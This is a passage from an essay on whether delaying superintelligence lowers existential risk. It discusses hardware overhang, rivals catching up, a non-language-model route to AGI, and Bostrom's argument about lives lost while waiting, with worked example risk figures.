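The result is much weaker for superintelligence, because it comes from state risk. If developing each new technology carries the same risk whenever people do it, developing them sooner doesn't change the total risk. In slides for a January 2025 talk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give building an AI with unknown but immediate effects as an example of this kind of risk. Under other assumptions, faster progress can raise or lower the total risk.

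They also give an example in which safety improves with calendar time while technology accelerates, and the acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. Alignment research only partly fits this example, because capable AI would speed up some of it, so the example doesn't settle whether faster AI progress raises risk.

Their more optimistic results assume that governments strike a sensible balance between safety and consumption. In a forum discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one critic objected that fear of being conquered can push countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. This objection is a serious problem for applying the model to AI, because companies and governments often cite competition with China as a reason to hurry.

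In a newer abstract, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. This is a good argument against stopping all technological progress, but a much weaker one against slowing AI while progress in medicine, energy and other fields continues.

### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is a stock of computing power that builds up during a delay and could make later AI progress more sudden. Suppose governments ban more capable models for five years but chipmakers carry on. If a company's computing power doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, it would have about a thousand times as much at the end of the ban as at the start.

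*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several ways a pause could backfire. One is that AI might advance explosively afterwards, giving people no chance to learn to live with weaker systems first. McAleese worries more that as hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build a superintelligence, including some too poor to employ a safety team. In the worst case, anyone with a personal computer could build one.

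A thousandfold increase is probably far too high. Companies buy chips largely because better AI makes money, so they would have less reason to keep doubling their stock during a ban. Research also speeds up less than computing power grows. Gan assumes that four times as much computing power makes capability research only twice as fast, so a thousand times as much would make it about 32 times as fast, which is still an enormous jump.

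Whether a longer timeline creates an overhang depends on why AGI is delayed. If AGI needs far more computing power than expected, the extra chips made during the delay only meet that higher requirement. If the delay comes from a missing idea or a ban, chips accumulate that could be used for AGI once the idea is found or the ban ends.

The extra hardware can also help with safety. In Gan's scenario, a company that starts a year late has four times the computing power it would have had. It can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the difference into safety research. But a company in a close race may use the extra power to go faster instead.

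Leading companies could avoid an overhang by buying as much hardware as they can now, but that could bring superintelligence sooner. McAleese suggests slowing hardware progress instead, which would keep the number of possible builders small without reducing the time available for alignment research. Chipmakers have strong incentives to refuse, so McAleese thinks restricting large amounts of computing power to trustworthy organisations is more feasible.

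### Competitors who catch up

Delay also gives followers time to catch up. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, which would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. If the leader halted for longer than that, the rival could take the lead.

Suppose the leader's AI has a 30% risk of causing a catastrophe, the rival's has a 50% risk, and the rival has a 10% chance of finishing first. The overall risk is 32%. The leader then pauses and uses the time to lower its AI's risk to 25%, but the pause also raises the rival's chance of finishing first to 40%. The overall risk rises to 35%.

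Bostrom adds that a pause could drive development into secret programmes or towards less scrupulous companies. If governments exempted national security work, more development might move to the military, where outsiders would see less of it and alignment might be handled less competently.

These objections apply mainly when one company or country slows down and the others don't. If AGI takes longer because it is harder to build, everyone has to wait. Even then, followers can close some of the gap with the leader, because copying a known result is usually easier than producing a new one. Greenblatt's Plan C requires the leading company to use its lead for safety work, and that lead would then be smaller. But if the leading company is the careless one, extra competition might let a more careful company build AGI first.

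### If another method reaches AGI

People who lengthened their timelines because language models seemed to be stalling also need to consider what will replace those models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects that language models will never reach AGI. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he argued that people who share this view can be confident that AGI isn't imminent, but he didn't see why they should be much more confident that it will go well. He would be slightly less worried if he thought language models were enough to reach AGI.

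One reason delay can fail to lower risk is that earlier safety work might not apply to a later AGI. McAleese noted in 2022 that research on current methods is more likely to be relevant if timelines are short. Suppose work on language models has lowered the risk from 60% to 40%. If AGI instead arrives ten years later, by a method to which only a quarter of that work applies, the risk starts again at 55%. If research then lowers it by one percentage point a year for those ten years, it falls to 45%, which is still higher than the 40% risk from the earlier AGI.

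Byrnes also thinks the new method could arrive suddenly. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he cites the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, as proof that a powerful general learning method exists. He describes the cortex as more or less one learning algorithm repeated throughout, which people use for everything from language to running companies. He guesses that someone who discovered a similar algorithm could train a human-level AI on roughly one gaming graphics card. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could then build superintelligence, and inspecting large data centres would do little to stop them.

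Superintelligence might also arrive with almost no warning. Byrnes estimates that getting there from the first impressive results would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*. Enough chips would already exist to run hundreds of millions of these systems, an extreme form of hardware overhang. He suspects that limits on large training runs would push researchers to look for better algorithms, which might bring this AI sooner. He still wants AGI to come later, because alignment research is progressing slowly and is nowhere near ready.

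Byrnes acknowledges that his numbers are guesses. The obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a simple and valuable method if it existed. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare but replies that an elegant idea can still take a long time to discover. He cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize.

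Language models might also find the new method themselves, though Byrnes expects them to help only as other research tools do. If they did much of the work, the companies with the best language models might find the method first and have capable AI available to study the new system. Byrnes wasn't sure this would matter, because he thinks the worst danger begins after the switch.

A new method may also keep much of the old one. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander compares AI methods to an evolutionary tree and asks how recently AGI and today's language models will have shared an ancestor. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks and probably deep learning, the approach behind nearly all modern AI. The more recent the shared ancestor, the more safety work should carry over. If AGI is a language model with a new way of learning from experience, developers might still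 be able to read its reasoning and train it on written principles. They might lose both methods if AGI shares only deep learning with today's models, though some tools for studying the inside of a network might still work.

Byrnes puts the split further back, since he doesn't think the brain's networks are "deep" in this sense. He writes that he may be the only full-time researcher on existential risk from AI who thinks a method outside deep learning is the most likely route. This apparent lack of agreement is a reason not to give the most sudden version of his scenario too much weight, though it doesn't make him wrong.

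The stall that made this case seem pressing also did not happen, since pretraining was still contributing to progress in late 2026. In a June 2026 update, Byrnes replied that "plateau" was a poor word choice. He thinks language models could keep improving while always lacking something essential, just as chess programs keep getting better at chess but will never take over the world. Recent progress therefore hasn't disproved his view, but it has removed the evidence that led most other people to consider it.

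### Lives lost while waiting

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom argues that delaying superintelligence could let people die whom it might have saved, but he doesn't deny that delay can make AI safer. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them.

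In his simplest model, people live an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. This compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't show that anyone should accept a 97% risk when they could wait for a lower one.

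His later models allow waiting, and the risk in them falls as safety research advances. The best delay is often a few years or less. The longest waits are best when safety progress is moderate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress makes it hardly worthwhile. In many cases he favours reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers would learn fastest when they could study the real system.

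About 62 million people would die during a year's delay, and superintelligence might have prevented some of those deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves, on average, about 80 million of the people now alive. If superintelligence would have prevented nearly all of the 62 million deaths, the two figures are close, and waiting would lose more lives than it saved if safety progress lowered the risk by somewhat less than one point a year. Counting years of life instead of deaths, as Bostrom does, would change the comparison, because many of those who die each year are old.

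Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the effect on future generations to later work, noting that his 2003 paper found very long delays could be worthwhile from their point of view if the delays lowered existential risk. He warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that choosing the best date overall would require considering other important factors too. In *full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström still reads the paper as mostly an argument for speed, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

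They disagree about whether a safer superintelligence is worth the lives lost while people wait for it. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's reasoning, want superintelligence soon, and still lower their p(doom) on learning that it will arrive ten years later than they expected.
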